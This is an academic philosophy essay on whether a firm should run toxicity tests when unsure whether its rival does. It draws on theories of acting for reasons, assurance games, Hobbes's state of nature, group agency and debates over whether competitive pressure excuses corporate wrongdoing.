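Even if the firm and its rival both run their tests, the firm may not be testing *because* its rival is. Hornsby (2007), in *A Disjunctive Conception of Acting for Reasons*, gives the example of Edmund, a skater who keeps to the edge of a pond because a normally reliable friend tells him the ice in the middle is thin. The friend has no idea whether it is thin and wants Edmund out of the middle for some other purpose, but the ice does happen to be thin. Edmund has a true belief and a good ground for it, but Hornsby denies that he keeps to the edge because the ice is thin, since the state of the ice had nothing to do with it. She concludes that someone can act for the reason that something is so only if he knows that it is so.

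The firm would be like Edmund if a consultant had made up a report that the rival was testing, and the report happened to be true. The firm would have matched its rival's conduct only by luck, because it would have kept testing even if the rival had stopped the month before.

Jonathan Dancy holds that people can act for the reason that something is so even when it isn't. On this view, a firm that tests because it wrongly believes its rival is testing has acted for the reason that its rival is testing. Hyman (2011) replies in *Acting for Reasons* that a reason can be either a premise from which someone's deliberation starts or a fact that guides them. He accepts that people can act on a premise that is false, and even on one they do not believe, but he argues that a fact can guide only those who know it.

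The distinction removes much of the disagreement. A firm can adopt "our rival complies" as a working assumption and test on that basis without knowing whether it is true. But if the firm wants its conduct to follow its rival's, it must be guided by what the rival actually does, not by an assumption.

Some philosophers think a connection weaker than knowledge is enough for acting on a reason. Cunningham, in *Knowledgeably Responding to Reasons*, discusses an objection that Hughes and Locke raised separately. In Locke's version of the skating story, Edmund's mother has inspected the ice and truthfully tells him it is thin. Unknown to him, the house is full of aliens disguised as his mother, who would have told him the ice was safe. Because he could easily have asked an alien, he seems not to know that the ice is thin. But Locke finds it obvious that Edmund stays off the ice because it is thin,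 since its thinness explains his belief. A firm that happened to pick the one genuine report from a drawer full of forgeries would be in the same position.

Cunningham, who defends the knowledge requirement, doubts that Locke's verdict is obvious. A fact can cause someone to do what it gives him reason to do without being the reason he acts on. Someone invited to climb a cliff may feel nervous, think nervousness a perfectly good reason to refuse, and then refuse in a fit of nerves unrelated to that thought. The example shows that a causal connection is not enough for acting on a reason, but it is less clear that Edmund is like the climber, since he does treat the thin ice as his reason. For a firm, the weaker condition may be more useful anyway, because it requires a reliable path from the rival's laboratory to the firm's decision but doesn't require ruling out every way the firm might have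 gone wrong.

### Can a reason that nobody can use create a duty?

If the firm cannot act for the reason that its rival complies, perhaps that reason cannot determine what the firm ought to do. Errol Lord argues for this, and Way sets out Lord's argument in *How Important Are Possessed Reasons?*. If certain reasons make it the case that someone ought to do something, that person must be able to do it for those reasons, which requires possessing them. So only possessed reasons can determine what anyone ought to do, and a rival's secret compliance cannot oblige the firm to run its tests.

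Lord supports the first step with Thomson's example of a man who comes home and reaches for the light switch. Through coincidences that nobody could foresee, turning it on will electrocute his neighbour. Thomson, an objectivist, thought the man ought not to turn it on. Lord answers that the man could comply only by doing something idiotic, such as stumbling about in the dark for no reason he could give, and that he could deserve no credit for it. A firm that ran its tests when all its evidence weighed against doing so would be in much the same position.

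Way answers with a case that he and Daniel Whiting devised. A doctor knows that one drug would save her patient's life and that another would only relieve pain. She can't give both and, without knowing it, can't give the lifesaving drug. Way thinks she therefore ought to give the painkiller. But since she believes she could save the patient, she would deserve little credit for choosing it. Lord replies that she would deserve some credit, for caring about the patient's pain. Way objects that giving the painkiller would still show gross indifference to the patient's life. If duties can require gross indifference, he argues, it is hard to see why they can't require idiocy.

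Way's case weakens the first step of Lord's argument, but it does not show that unknown facts about a rival create duties. The doctor knows that the painkiller relieves pain, which is the reason for giving it. She is wrong only about what else she can do. A firm that knows nothing about its rival's tests isn't even aware of the reason. Someone can also reject Lord's argument and still think, because of the miners case, that the firm's duty depends on its evidence.

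Lord also holds that possessed reasons have to be facts. If a firm's rival appears to comply but does not, Lord cannot say that the firm's reason for testing is that its rival complies, so he says that its reason is that its rival seems to comply. Schroeder (2019), in *The Importance of Being in a Position to Know*, doubts that such substitutes are good enough. In one example, Bernie reasonably believes that his glass contains gin and tonic, but it contains petrol. The glass's appearance gives him a much weaker reason to take a sip than he would have if it really contained gin and tonic. Yet he seems no less rational than a similar drinker whose glass does contain it. Schroeder prefers to say that the most basic kind of reason need not be true. On this view, the deceived firm and a well-informed firm have the same reason from their own points of view, but only the well-informed firm's reason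 is also a fact.

### Is "they probably comply" reason enough?

Most of these arguments are about people who believe something outright. A firm that is 75% sure that its rival complies has no such belief, since it would not assert that the rival complies and doesn't know that it does. But the firm may know that the rival's product passed a quick check, and that passing makes compliance 75% likely. It can act for that reason even on Hornsby's strict view, because it knows both facts.

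Above the threshold, that reason is good enough to act on, but it is weaker than the one it replaces. A firm that knew its rival was complying would gain 1 by complying too. As its confidence falls, the reason gradually weakens. The firm gains an average of 0.7 at 90% confidence, 0.25 at 75%, and nothing at two thirds, even though compliance is still more likely than not.

It is also a different kind of reason, because a rival that cheats and passes the check gives the firm the same ground for complying as an honest one does. This hardly matters if the firm's motive was to avoid losing by a standard it favours, since it then cares about how it does on average. But if its motive was fairness to a competitor that is bearing its share, it is now being fair to a competitor that is only probably doing so. That may be the most anyone can do for a stranger, but it is different from returning a favour.

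### "We can't" and "we won't"

Firms that break a standard often say that they cannot follow it while others may be breaking it. David Estlund, in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), gives a test for such claims. On his account, a person can do something if trying and not giving up would tend to succeed. A man who cannot bring himself to be less selfish may be certain never to try, but that makes him unwilling rather than unable. Estlund accepts that people have no duty to do what they cannot do, but he denies that being unwilling releases them from a duty, even if nearly everyone is unwilling.

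A firm that has no laboratory and no way of hiring one cannot run the tests, but a firm that would lose its market by running them still can. That loss may well affect what anyone can reasonably ask of the firm, but the firm should argue from it as a loss, not as an inability. If the managers say "we can't" when they mean that they would lose two points, they are claiming a complete exemption on grounds that support at most a partial one.

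A firm that doesn't know whether its rival is running its tests can still run or skip its own, but it cannot reliably match its rival. Similarly, someone who doesn't know a safe's combination could enter any combination, including the right one, but can open the safe only by luck. On the matching reading, then, the firm cannot reliably do what it has reason to do. On the other readings, its reason is to run the tests, which it can do. A firm that says it couldn't act on its reason should therefore be asked whether it was unable to run the tests or unable to find out what its rival was doing.

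### What does the firm owe in the meantime?

A firm may be right to hold off on running the tests for now and still have a duty to act in other ways. Rawls thought that everyone has a natural duty of justice with two parts: to comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them, and to help set up just arrangements that do not yet exist, provided this does not burden them too much. The second part doesn't depend on what rivals are doing. A firm that is too unsure of its competitor to run the tests could still lobby for an inspectorate, help pay for one, or work on a faster test that would reduce the loss from complying alone.

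One objection is that the duty doesn't tell the firm which arrangement to support. The larger firm may sincerely and with good reason favour a government inspector, and the smaller one a trade association. If each works hard for its own scheme and neither scheme gets built, both firms will have done their duty without gaining any assurance. The duty probably has to include a willingness to accept a second-best scheme that others are more likely to join.

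Regan, whose example the miners case is based on, was concerned with this kind of failure, in which each person separately does the right thing but the result is bad. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) he imagines two people who each have a button. If both push, the world gains 10 units of value, if neither pushes it gains 6, and if only one pushes it gains nothing. When neither pushes, each has done the best he could given what the other did, but the result is 4 units worse than if both had pushed. Regan proposes that each person should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best result possible, given how those who aren't cooperating behave. If both people follow this rule and recognise that they both do, they will both push.

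Estlund later described a similar failure in *Utopophobia* (2020). A patient needs one surgeon to operate and another to stitch the wound, and an operation without stitches would only make his death more painful. Both surgeons plan to play golf instead. Neither ought to turn up if the other won't, so each can defend his own absence by pointing to the other's. Under Regan's rule, both are at fault because neither was ready to join the other.

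A firm can follow Regan's rule only if it can find out who else is following it, and it lacks that information. If its search fails, the rule requires it to do the best it can given how the others behave, and if it doesn't know that either, it has only its 50% estimate to go on. The rule still requires the firm to look for cooperators and make itself easy to find, and the firm can't use its rival's silence as an excuse to stop looking.

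Liam Murphy asks how much people must do when they know others are not doing their share. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), he argues that a duty to benefit others should not demand a greater sacrifice from anyone than it would if everybody complied, because it is unfair to make those who comply do more to make up for those who don't. In the firms' table, joint compliance leaves each firm 4 better off than joint defection, and complying alone leaves it 2 worse off. If joint defection is the right baseline for measuring sacrifice, a duty within Murphy's limit would never require a firm to comply alone.

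Critics of Murphy's limit describe two adults who walk past a pond where two children are drowning. If both adults helped, each would have to rescue one child. One walks away, and the other could easily save both children. It is hard to believe that he may stop after saving one, yet the limit seems to allow this if the second rescue would require any extra sacrifice. Murphy also proposed the limit for duties of beneficence, so it suits some standards better than others. An agreement to fund a poison-treatment centre would create such a duty, and a firm could reasonably refuse to pay its rival's half. The limit suits toxicity tests less well, because a firm runs them mainly to avoid poisoning its own customers, who are no safer when a competitor also skips its tests.

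## Do organisations face the same problem as individuals in a state of nature?

The two firms have so far behaved like two people, each with one opinion of its rival and one set of payoffs. Hobbes invites this comparison when he likens kings to gladiators. But Bull (1981), in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, points out that Hobbes then qualifies it. Hobbes says that because kings in this posture protect "the industry of their subjects", they do not cause the misery that individuals suffer without government. A farmer whose king is in a state of nature with the neighbouring king can still sow a field and expect to harvest it, because the farmer himself lives under a government.

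In 1979, the political theorist Charles Beitz doubted that the facts support Hobbes, and the harm war does to farmers in an army's path probably supports his doubt. He added that even if Hobbes was right, states could still want an agreement, though they would need it less urgently than individuals do.

Models of the state of nature generally assume four things about individuals, which hold to different degrees for states and firms.

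| Assumption | Individuals | States | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Yes, since the weakest can kill the strongest | No | No |
| Danger of sudden death | Yes | Rarely, apart from nuclear war | Often, but insolvency is not quite death |
| One mind that bears its own losses | Yes | No, since subjects bear most of them | No, since owners, lenders, staff and customers share them |
| No authority above | Yes | Yes | No, but the law lets rivals ruin one another |

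### Equality and sudden death

Bull argues that anarchy is intolerable for Hobbes's individuals because they are all equally vulnerable to one another, and that states are less vulnerable. He cites Spinoza's observation that a person has to sleep, falls ill and grows old, while a commonwealth can maintain a defence that does not depend on any one member. He also cites Clausewitz, who held that war is never a single instantaneous blow and that even defeat may be only "a passing evil". Unlike a person killed in his sleep, a state can see what its rival has done between blows and respond, as the players in a repeated game can.

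Bull argued in 1981 that the spread of nuclear weapons had not made states equally vulnerable, as individuals are in Hobbes's state of nature, even though these weapons could destroy a whole people in one blow. He added that their spread had not driven states towards a world government, since many people thought that the shared fear of destruction made anarchy safer.

Some states are also more vulnerable than others. Islands have at times been safer than countries with land frontiers, and Canada between the wars was safer than Belgium. The National Interest's *What Hobbes Really Said* replies that Hobbes's idea of equality already allows for this, because weak states, like weak people, can threaten strong ones by forming alliances. It also argues that Hobbes never meant the analogy to be strict, because people who live under a government have much less reason to threaten foreigners. This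 is a good defence of Hobbes, but it also means that his model of individuals cannot simply be applied to states.

Inequality can make the firms' problem easier. Suppose a late product would cost a large firm only 0.5 but would cost its small rival 6. By the confidence formula, the large firm needs to be only 33% sure that its rival will cooperate, while the small one needs to be 86% sure. The large firm also risks less by running its tests first, where the small firm can see them. If the alternative is joint defection, going first is worth the risk for the large firm when the chance that its rival's T is 3 is above one in nine. For a firm in the standing example, which would lose 2, that chance would have to be above one in three.

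Firms cease to exist more often than states do. Silver and Garofalo, in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, cite an American government figure that half of new businesses do not survive their first five years. But it is not obvious that a firm's end is bad for it in the way that death is bad for a person. *The National Interest* describes a similar objection about states, which can survive great destruction, or cease to exist because their members happily vote to merge with a neighbour. A firm's owners may also be happy to sell it to a competitor. Silver and Garofalo observe that even bankruptcy may not be against a firm's interest, depending on what the firm is for.

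### How incentives change the game

Suppose that a firm that falls behind will become insolvent, so S drops from −2 to −6. The firm still prefers to comply if its rival does. However, it now risks losing 6 to gain 1, so its confidence threshold rises from two thirds to six sevenths, or about 86%.

A firm may also not receive all of the benefit of joint compliance. When its rival complies, a firm in the standing example gains 1 by complying rather than defecting. Suppose this gain comes from a reputation for careful testing, and half of it goes to the firm's insurers and distributors. R then falls from 4 to 3.5, and the threshold rises to 80%. If R falls below 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and the firm does better by defecting even when it is certain that its rival complies, however sincerely its leaders believe in the standard.

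| Situation | R | S | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing example | 4 | −2 | 67% |
| Falling behind means insolvency | 4 | −6 | 86% |
| Half the gain from complying goes elsewhere | 3.5 | −2 | 80% |
| Both | 3.5 | −6 | 92% |
| More than the whole gain is lost | Below 3 | −2 or −6 | None: prisoner's dilemma |

States can lose the benefit of joint restraint for a different reason. On Bull's reading, Hobbes's states seek security through superior power, which two rivals cannot both have. Bull thinks Hobbes's argument implies that this conflict of interest is real, whereas modern writers on arms races often blame mistaken perceptions, which better information might correct. If a state wants superiority, mutual restraint gives it little of what it wants, so its R may be too low for an assurance game. The same is true of a firm that cares only about its rank in the market.

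A company's owners lose less from insolvency than the company does. Rich (2016), in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, notes that limited liability protects investors from bearing the full risk of a company's actions. This has two opposite effects on the firms. One is to make the owners slightly more willing to comply. If they have only 5 at stake, an S of −6 is only −5 for them, and their threshold for complying falls from 86% to 83%.

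But limited liability also protects owners from the consequences of defecting. Suppose that skipping the tests creates a 10% chance of poisoning customers, for which a court would award damages of 30. Owners who had to pay the full damages would lose 3 on average by skipping the tests. This would have the same effect as the inspector's fine of 3 in the standing example, so the firm should comply whatever its rival did. If limited liability caps the owners' loss at 5, they lose only 0.5 on average. T falls to 2.5 and P to −0.5, so they still need to be 50% sure that the rival will comply. In this example, limited liability restores both firms' need for assurance.

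### Whose payoffs are they?

In the running example, a firm that accepts the standard gets less satisfaction from winning the market. This is easy to imagine when one person owns the business. But in a large company, winning the market still brings in the same money, and the people who receive it may not share the managers' scruples.

The managers may not act on their own scruples either. Suppose a chief executive values the four outcomes as in the standing example, but gets a bonus if the firm wins the market. If the bonus is worth more than 1 to him, his T is above 4 and he faces a prisoner's dilemma. His S may also be lower than the firm's, since a board might dismiss him for launching a product late. The benefits of joint compliance may arrive only after he has retired, which lowers his R. A rival that wants to predict the firm's behaviour should consider how the firm pays its managers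 as well as what they say.

Competition may also change which firms are left in the trade. Kenneth Waltz, whose structural realism explains conflict by the absence of any authority over states, compared states to firms in a market in *Theory of International Politics*. *State of nature versus states as firms* (Tong, 2024) argues that this comparison suits Waltz's theory better than the state of nature does, partly because it accounts for how the international system transforms the attributes of states. A market could transform firms in a similar way. If half the firms in a trade run their tests and firms meet at random, those that test earn an average of 1 in money and those that skip the tests earn an average of 3. Firms that skip the tests can therefore grow faster and buy up the others. Firms that accept the standard could become rare even if the winners didn't intend it and nobody changed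 their mind.

### Acting for other people

Individuals who comply and are exploited have risked their own interests, while governments and managers risk other people's. Jaede (2015), in *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*, traces some of the differences between states and individuals to Hobbes's view that a commonwealth is an artefact. The National Interest points out that, for Hobbes, a person in the state of nature must put self-preservation first, but a sovereign must secure both his subjects' safety and the "other contentments of life". A state's payoffs should therefore reflect how its subjects fare.

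Leaders might be less free than individuals to take a chance on a rival. Chris Naticchia defends a version of this view in a chapter of Lloyd's *Hobbes Today* (2013). On his account, leaders get their authority from the consent of their subjects, who give it for the sake of peace, defence and a comfortable life. A leader who knowingly sacrifices the national interest for international justice therefore acts outside that authority. The sacrifice may still be worth making, but Naticchia thinks it has a moral downside that its supporters should admit.

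Several philosophers reject the idea that acting for others can override ordinary morality. Beitz argues that leaders may do for their people only what the people may do for themselves. Allen Buchanan argues that nobody can escape basic moral obligations by becoming someone's agent. Marshall Cohen compares the statesman to a company president who claims a duty to sell thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, to benefit his shareholders. Naticchia replies that these objections refute only the view that leaders may do anything that serves the national interest, and leave open whether leaders may do something that doesn't serve it.

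In the assurance game, a manager who is sufficiently sure that the rival will comply faces no conflict, because complying is also best for the investors. Below that threshold, a manager who runs the tests risks the investors' money, and Naticchia's argument suggests that he would need their permission. That seems right if the standard asks firms to contribute to some good cause. It is less convincing for toxicity tests, because the investors themselves have no right to poison customers. A trustee who pays an estate's debts makes the heirs poorer without exceeding his authority, and a manager who avoids poisoning people in the investors' name could argue that he is also acting within his.

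A manager may also leave before the tests are finished. Suppose a firm is 70% sure that its rival's present management would complete a year of tests. If there is a 20% chance that a new chief executive will take over during the year, and half of new chief executives would cancel the tests, the firm should be only 63% sure that they will be completed. That is below the threshold, even though nobody at the rival has lied. Elections create the same problem for states.

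Organisations can also be steadier than their leaders. Rich describes a corporation as a group agent that is more or less stable over time and accepts that it owes an explanation when it breaks with its past. If a company has a long record of completing what earlier managers began, its rivals have some reason to give less weight to a change of leadership.

### What the law does and does not secure

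States have not created a government above themselves. One reason, Bull suggests, is that individuals form a commonwealth partly to defend themselves against outsiders, but mankind as a whole has no outsiders to fear. Firms, by contrast, are already subject to governments, so it may seem absurd to place them in a state of nature.

Silver and Garofalo, who ask whether competition can excuse corporate wrongdoing, argue that many firms are in a state of nature. They interpret the state of nature as a relation between particular parties. In a civil war, for example, members of one faction may share an authority with one another but not with the other faction. To take people out of the state of nature, an authority must make rules and settle disputes, enforce its decisions, and leave people generally secure. The state protects firms from arson and fraud, but it lets one firm drive another out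 of business by cutting prices, and often encourages such contests because customers benefit from them.

They compare this to a government that forces people to fight to the death for an audience and makes rules for the fight. The rules, which might include a ban on alliances, do not make the contestants any safer. Similarly, a firm cannot rely on regulation that its competitors helped to write. Most employees, however, have courts, police and perhaps unemployment benefit, so they usually survive the ruin of the firm. They resemble Hobbes's subjects, who can go about their work while their kings point weapons at one another.

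The comparison with a fight to the death is too strong, since investors can usually sell their shares and leave. It also doesn't show whether each firm has assurance that the other will meet a particular standard. Their government might reliably prevent arson but do nothing about toxicity tests. Only the failure to act on tests matters to the firms' problem, and a legislature can correct it by requiring the tests and paying inspectors to enforce them. Firms therefore have a solution that states lack, provided the inspectors are competent and independent of the firms.

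Competition law can make the problem worse, because it commonly forbids rivals to agree on prices or output. A court might see an agreement to keep a new compound off the market for a year as a cartel. The firms' lawyers may therefore advise them not to discuss the tests at all, which would rule out the kind of promise that worked well in Charness's experiment. If the firms made an agreement anyway and expected an average penalty of 1.5 each for carrying it out, R would fall to 2.5 and they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. A law requiring the tests would remove this danger, because the firms would no longer need a private agreement.

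### Seeing inside an organisation

A person can keep an intention to himself, but a company that skips a year of toxicity tests usually has to involve other people, because somebody must cancel the laboratory bookings, reassign the toxicologists and sign the accounts. Rich argues that someone who learns of wrongdoing in their own organisation has a responsibility, as a member, to make it known, and that a mere neighbour of the wrongdoer would not have this responsibility. A report may reach only the board or an auditor, but some will go further.

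The absence of a leak can then be evidence that the firm ran its tests. Suppose fifty employees would know if the firm had skipped them, and each independently has a 2% chance of revealing it in time for the rival to respond. The chance that at least one does is about 64%. If the rival began 50% sure that the firm would comply, hearing nothing should raise its confidence to about 73%, which is enough for it to run its own tests. If only five employees would know, the chance of a leak is about 10%, and hearing nothing raises the rival's confidence only to about 53%.

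The larger figure depends on employees acting independently. Rich discusses the worries that members of a group follow one another into wrongdoing and that companies divide knowledge among people who each see only a part. One technician may know that a test is late and another may know that its budget is gone, while neither knows that the firm has abandoned it. If a large organisation divides work this way, it is harder to see into than you would expect from its number of employees.

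### What is it for an organisation to accept a standard?

Even a rival that can see inside the firm must decide what counts as the firm accepting the standard. Silver and Garofalo describe a long dispute over whether firms can literally have responsibilities. Some philosophers and economists regard a company as a legal fiction, others treat statements about it as statements about its shareholders or employees, and a third group considers it an agent in its own right. Rich takes the third view and combines it with Peter French's account, in which individuals' acts count as the company's when they follow its decision-making procedures.

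On that account, a founder's sincere speech in favour of testing does not show that the company accepts the standard if the people who set its budget can ignore it. To accept the standard, the company would have to follow procedures that would make it give up the market when a rival had complied. An individual can accept a standard by changing his mind, but an organisation may also have to change its rules on budgets, bonuses and product launches.

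A board may fail to hold a coherent view even if all its members are reasonable, a problem Christian List and Philip Pettit analyse in *Group Agency* (2011). Applied to a firm, the problem can arise when three directors consider whether rivals are complying, whether the firm should comply if they are, and whether the firm should comply. Each director thinks the firm should comply only if the answer to both of the first two questions is yes.

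| | Are rivals complying? | If they are, should the firm comply? | Should the firm comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First director** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Second director** | Yes | No | No |
| **Third director** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each director's views are consistent. Two directors believe that rivals are complying, and two accept the conditional reason, yet two vote against complying. Even accurate minutes would show that the firm accepts the conditional reason, believes its rivals are complying and has decided to skip its tests. A rival that saw only the first two votes would expect the firm to comply.

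The board could vote only on the first two questions and let the answer to the third follow from them. The firm would then have a coherent position and would comply, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. This procedure gives the second director a reason to vote dishonestly. He believes rivals are complying but does not want the firm to comply. If he votes that rivals aren't complying, the majority on the first question changes, and he gets the result he wants.

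Alternatively, the board could vote only on whether to comply. The firm would then skip its tests, but no single explanation would have majority support, since one director would say that rivals are cheating and another that their conduct doesn't matter. List and Pettit showed in earlier work that the difficulty is general. No voting procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts every consistent combination of individual views, gives every member equal weight, and treats all questions alike. To be coherent, a group must give up one of these conditions, as the board does when it gives the first two questions priority.

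The directors can also disagree about probabilities. Suppose all three accept the standing payoffs but are 80%, 70% and 30% sure that the rival will comply. Two of them are above the threshold, so the board votes to comply. If the board averages their estimates instead, it is 60% sure, which is below the threshold, so it should defect. A rival trying to work out how sure the firm is would have to know which procedure the board uses. An individual in the state of nature has only one estimate, so this problem doesn't arise.

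### Do groups trust one another less?

Psychologists have often compared how individuals and groups behave in conflicts of interest. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut et al., 2003) combined 130 such comparisons. In a typical experiment, two people play a prisoner's dilemma or a similar game against each other, and two small groups play the same game. Interactions between groups were generally more competitive than those between individuals. The review attributes this to greed and fear, since groups are more tempted to exploit their opponents and more likely to expect exploitation.

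The difference was larger when the conflict of interest was severe and when members decided as a group instead of separately. It was smaller when the experimenters had the opponent reciprocate, which suggests that groups cooperate more when they can see that the other side will cooperate in return. Two firms that cannot observe each other cannot see this. The difference was also larger when the two sides could talk freely. Charness's senders and receivers were individuals, so his results may overstate how well promises would work between companies.

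Another experiment seems to point in the opposite direction. *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination* (Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter, 2010) reports on 825 people who played six coordination games, either as individuals or in teams of three that made each decision jointly. In these games, players do well when their choices match, and some matching choices pay everyone more than other matching choices do. Teams reached the more profitable outcomes much more often than individuals did.

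These findings need not conflict, because the games have different payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, discussion may help a group see more clearly that defecting earns more whatever the other side does. In a coordination game, discussion may help a group see that everyone would gain by choosing the best joint outcome, and that other groups can see this too. Better reasoning about self-interest would then produce more defection in the prisoner's dilemma and more cooperation in the coordination game. Greed matters less in the coordination game, because nobody gains by departing from the best outcome once the others have chosen it.

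The firms' assurance game lies somewhere between these, because fear of complying alone can still prevent cooperation. The teams in Feri and colleagues' study knew the payoffs and had no reason to suspect that another team was playing a prisoner's dilemma. But a board that cannot tell whether its rival's T is 3 or 6 may deliberate just as carefully and decide to defect.

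## Does competition excuse a firm that breaks the standard?

Suppose a firm's board doubts that a rival is running toxicity tests, so it skips its own and sells a compound that poisons some customers. The directors say they believed in testing but competition left them no choice. They could mean that skipping the tests was not wrong, or that it was wrong but nobody should blame the firm.

Philosophers call the first defence a *justification* and the second an *excuse*. Someone who breaks a neighbour's window to rescue a child from a fire has a justification. In Silver and Garofalo's example of an excuse, Jill poisons Mary's tea with white powder from a bag that someone else had labelled "sugar". Poisoning a person normally shows ill will or indifference towards her. Jill's act shows neither, because she relied on the label, so it would be unfair to blame her.

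The difference affects what the firm should do afterwards. If it had a justification, it can skip the tests again next year without doing wrong. If it had only an excuse, it wronged the people it poisoned, and it has reason to compensate them and to change whatever led it to skip the tests. Silver and Garofalo add that a moral excuse would not remove the firm's legal liability to its victims.

Writers disagree about whether competition justifies breaking the standard or only excuses it. Green (1991), in *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?*, looks for a justification, while Joseph Heath, in *"But Everyone Else Is Doing It"* (2018), treats competition as an excuse. Kavka (1983), in *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right*, thinks competition can justify breaking a rule, and also allows an excuse when a firm has a great deal at stake and the harm to others only slightly outweighs that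 stake. Hobbes's position is unclear, because his permission to use every advantage of war sounds like a justification, but his claim that the laws of nature still bind in conscience suggests that breaking them remains wrong.

A more radical defence is that ordinary morality does not govern competitors. Heath has argued that market transactions have their own adversarial morality, unlike the administered transactions inside a company. Baily (2024), in *Reconciling Traditional Morality and the Morality of Competition*, replies that Heath's argument fails and that ordinary moral norms can accommodate competitive conduct. On either view, the chemical firms need no excuse for winning a rival's customers by cutting prices, but they presumably need one for selling those customers a compound that might poison them, since even an adversarial morality limits how competitors may win.

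### Who can claim the excuse?

Silver and Garofalo draw two conditions for the excuse from Hobbes. First, the actor has no assurance that others will follow the norms that protect it. Second, it has to break a norm to avoid a setback that would probably leave it unable to secure its *vital interests*, which are the interests it cannot be morally required to give up. A person's vital interests include what makes life worth living as well as survival.

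Because of the second condition, a firm can benefit from defecting and still have no excuse for it. In the standing example, a firm that thinks its rival is 50% likely to comply gets 0.5 more on average by skipping its tests, and it would lose 2 by complying alone. If it can easily absorb that loss, it has no excuse for skipping them. It might have one if the loss would make it insolvent.

Most people who work for a firm cannot claim the excuse, even if the firm can, because the state would still secure their vital interests if the firm failed. If a manager threatens to dismiss a toxicologist unless she falsifies a report, she might plead duress, but her excuse would be the threat, not market competition. Silver and Garofalo accept that the state does not secure everyone's vital interests, particularly in very poor communities.

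If competition gives a firm an excuse for breaking the standard, a manager may feel obliged to break it to protect the firm, even though he has no such excuse himself. Silver and Garofalo leave open whether his duty to the firm could justify doing so.

The firm can claim the excuse only if it is a moral agent with vital interests of its own that matter morally. Many writers who accept that companies are agents deny that their interests matter morally. List and Pettit deny that group agents have rights of their own, because a company cannot feel pain. Thomas Donaldson does grant companies some minimal rights, including a right to exist. Silver and Garofalo take no side but think that few people will accept everything the excuse requires.

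Kavka avoids these assumptions by basing a company's right to protect itself on the rights of its members. On his view, a company's survival matters only if its collapse would seriously damage the lives of its owners or employees, which he thinks it usually would. Silver and Garofalo reply that those people are not in a state of nature, so the company cannot claim an excuse on their behalf. Their reply is persuasive in a country with generous unemployment benefits, but less so in a one-company town without them. They also say that very small firms do not count as agents, which has the odd result that a conglomerate might have the excuse while a two-person laboratory could not.

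Even if the firm has no excuse, some of its critics may be in no position to blame it. Silver and Garofalo argue that people who would have done the same are hypocrites if they blame the firm, and that a society shares responsibility for the results if it designs a ruthless market and benefits from it. Politicians and satisfied customers should perhaps temper their criticism. But a customer poisoned by the compound can still complain, and a court can still award her damages.

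### Who judges the danger?

Kavka distinguishes *defensive* violations, which a firm commits to avoid being disadvantaged by complying when others don't, from *offensive* violations, which it commits to gain an advantage over firms that comply. Only defensive violations can be permissible. The distinction would separate a firm whose T is 3, which skips its tests out of fear, from a firm whose T is 6, which skips them to win the market.

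However, outsiders cannot tell which kind of firm they are looking at. Heath objects that everyone tends to regard their own violations as defensive and everyone else's as offensive, so they all "feel morally entitled to defect". The distinction could then make distrust worse, because a firm has less reason to expect its rival to comply if it knows how easily the rival can excuse itself.

Silver and Garofalo answer Heath with a criterion borrowed from the study of business strategy. A firm has the excuse only if breaking the norm was necessary to avoid a *competitive disadvantage*. The disadvantage must be one that a reasonable management would have recognised, however threatened the actual managers felt. It must also be a net disadvantage, so a firm that can pay for its tests and still stay ahead has no excuse. A firm that had a less harmful way of keeping up has no excuse either. The firm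 has to show that breaking the norm was necessary, but only judged by what was reasonable to expect.

Under this criterion, a firm may sometimes break a norm before anyone else does. If the first product on the market gains a large advantage, a firm with good reason to expect its rival to skip the tests might have an excuse for skipping them first. It would not have that excuse in a trade where latecomers do just as well.

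Many duties still hold under the test. Monopolies and firms under government protection have little to fear from rivals, so they cannot use the excuse. Most firms also cannot use it to refuse occasional help. Silver and Garofalo argue that few companies could have cited competition as a reason not to make protective equipment for a short time during the Covid pandemic, though ventilators were expensive enough to be a possible exception. Competition is most likely to excuse firms from continuing costs, such as a year of tests on every new compound.

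Robert Hughes, in *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, lists steps a law-abiding firm could try first when a rival is cheating: suing, lobbying for stricter enforcement, organising a boycott, cutting other costs or producing on a smaller scale. He warns that businesspeople may deceive themselves into thinking an honest firm cannot survive. A judge could reasonably ask the chemical firm which of these steps it had considered, and a board that had considered none would struggle to show that it had no choice.

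The competitive disadvantage test is more objective than Kavka's, but it can excuse too much. A firm can trail its rival for decades and remain profitable, so only a large or growing disadvantage threatens its survival. The test also doesn't reliably separate frightened firms from greedy ones. If complying alone would bankrupt both a firm whose T is 3 and a firm whose T is 6, both seem to pass, although the second would have skipped its tests even if it had been certain that its rival would comply. Silver and Garofalo say that the violation must be meant to protect a vital interest, which would exclude the greedy firm, but a judge would then again have to work out what the directors were thinking.

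### What if the rival was honest?

Kavka describes two distrustful rivals in a stalled lift, each pointing a gun at the other. Pointing a gun at someone is normally wrong, but here it is a reasonable means of defence for each man because the other is aiming at him. Neither need be at fault, since a usually reliable source may have mistakenly told each that the other was out to kill him. Kavka then fills the lift with children who could die in a shootout, which makes it much less clear that either man may keep pointing his gun.

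Kavka places four restrictions on defensive violations. The first two, which he takes from Hobbes, are that no effective authority punishes violations and that the firm is vulnerable to its rivals. The third is that its members' vital interests depend on its survival. The fourth, which the children illustrate, is that the firm's interests at stake must outweigh the harm to bystanders and to competitors who still comply. He applies these to a company tempted to advertise a dangerous product deceptively because an unscrupulous competitor does so. If the company is only somewhat vulnerable and might get help from the courts, he thinks the deception would be wrong, since it would hurt consumers and an honest third company. Skipping toxicity tests likewise endangers consumers and honest competitors.

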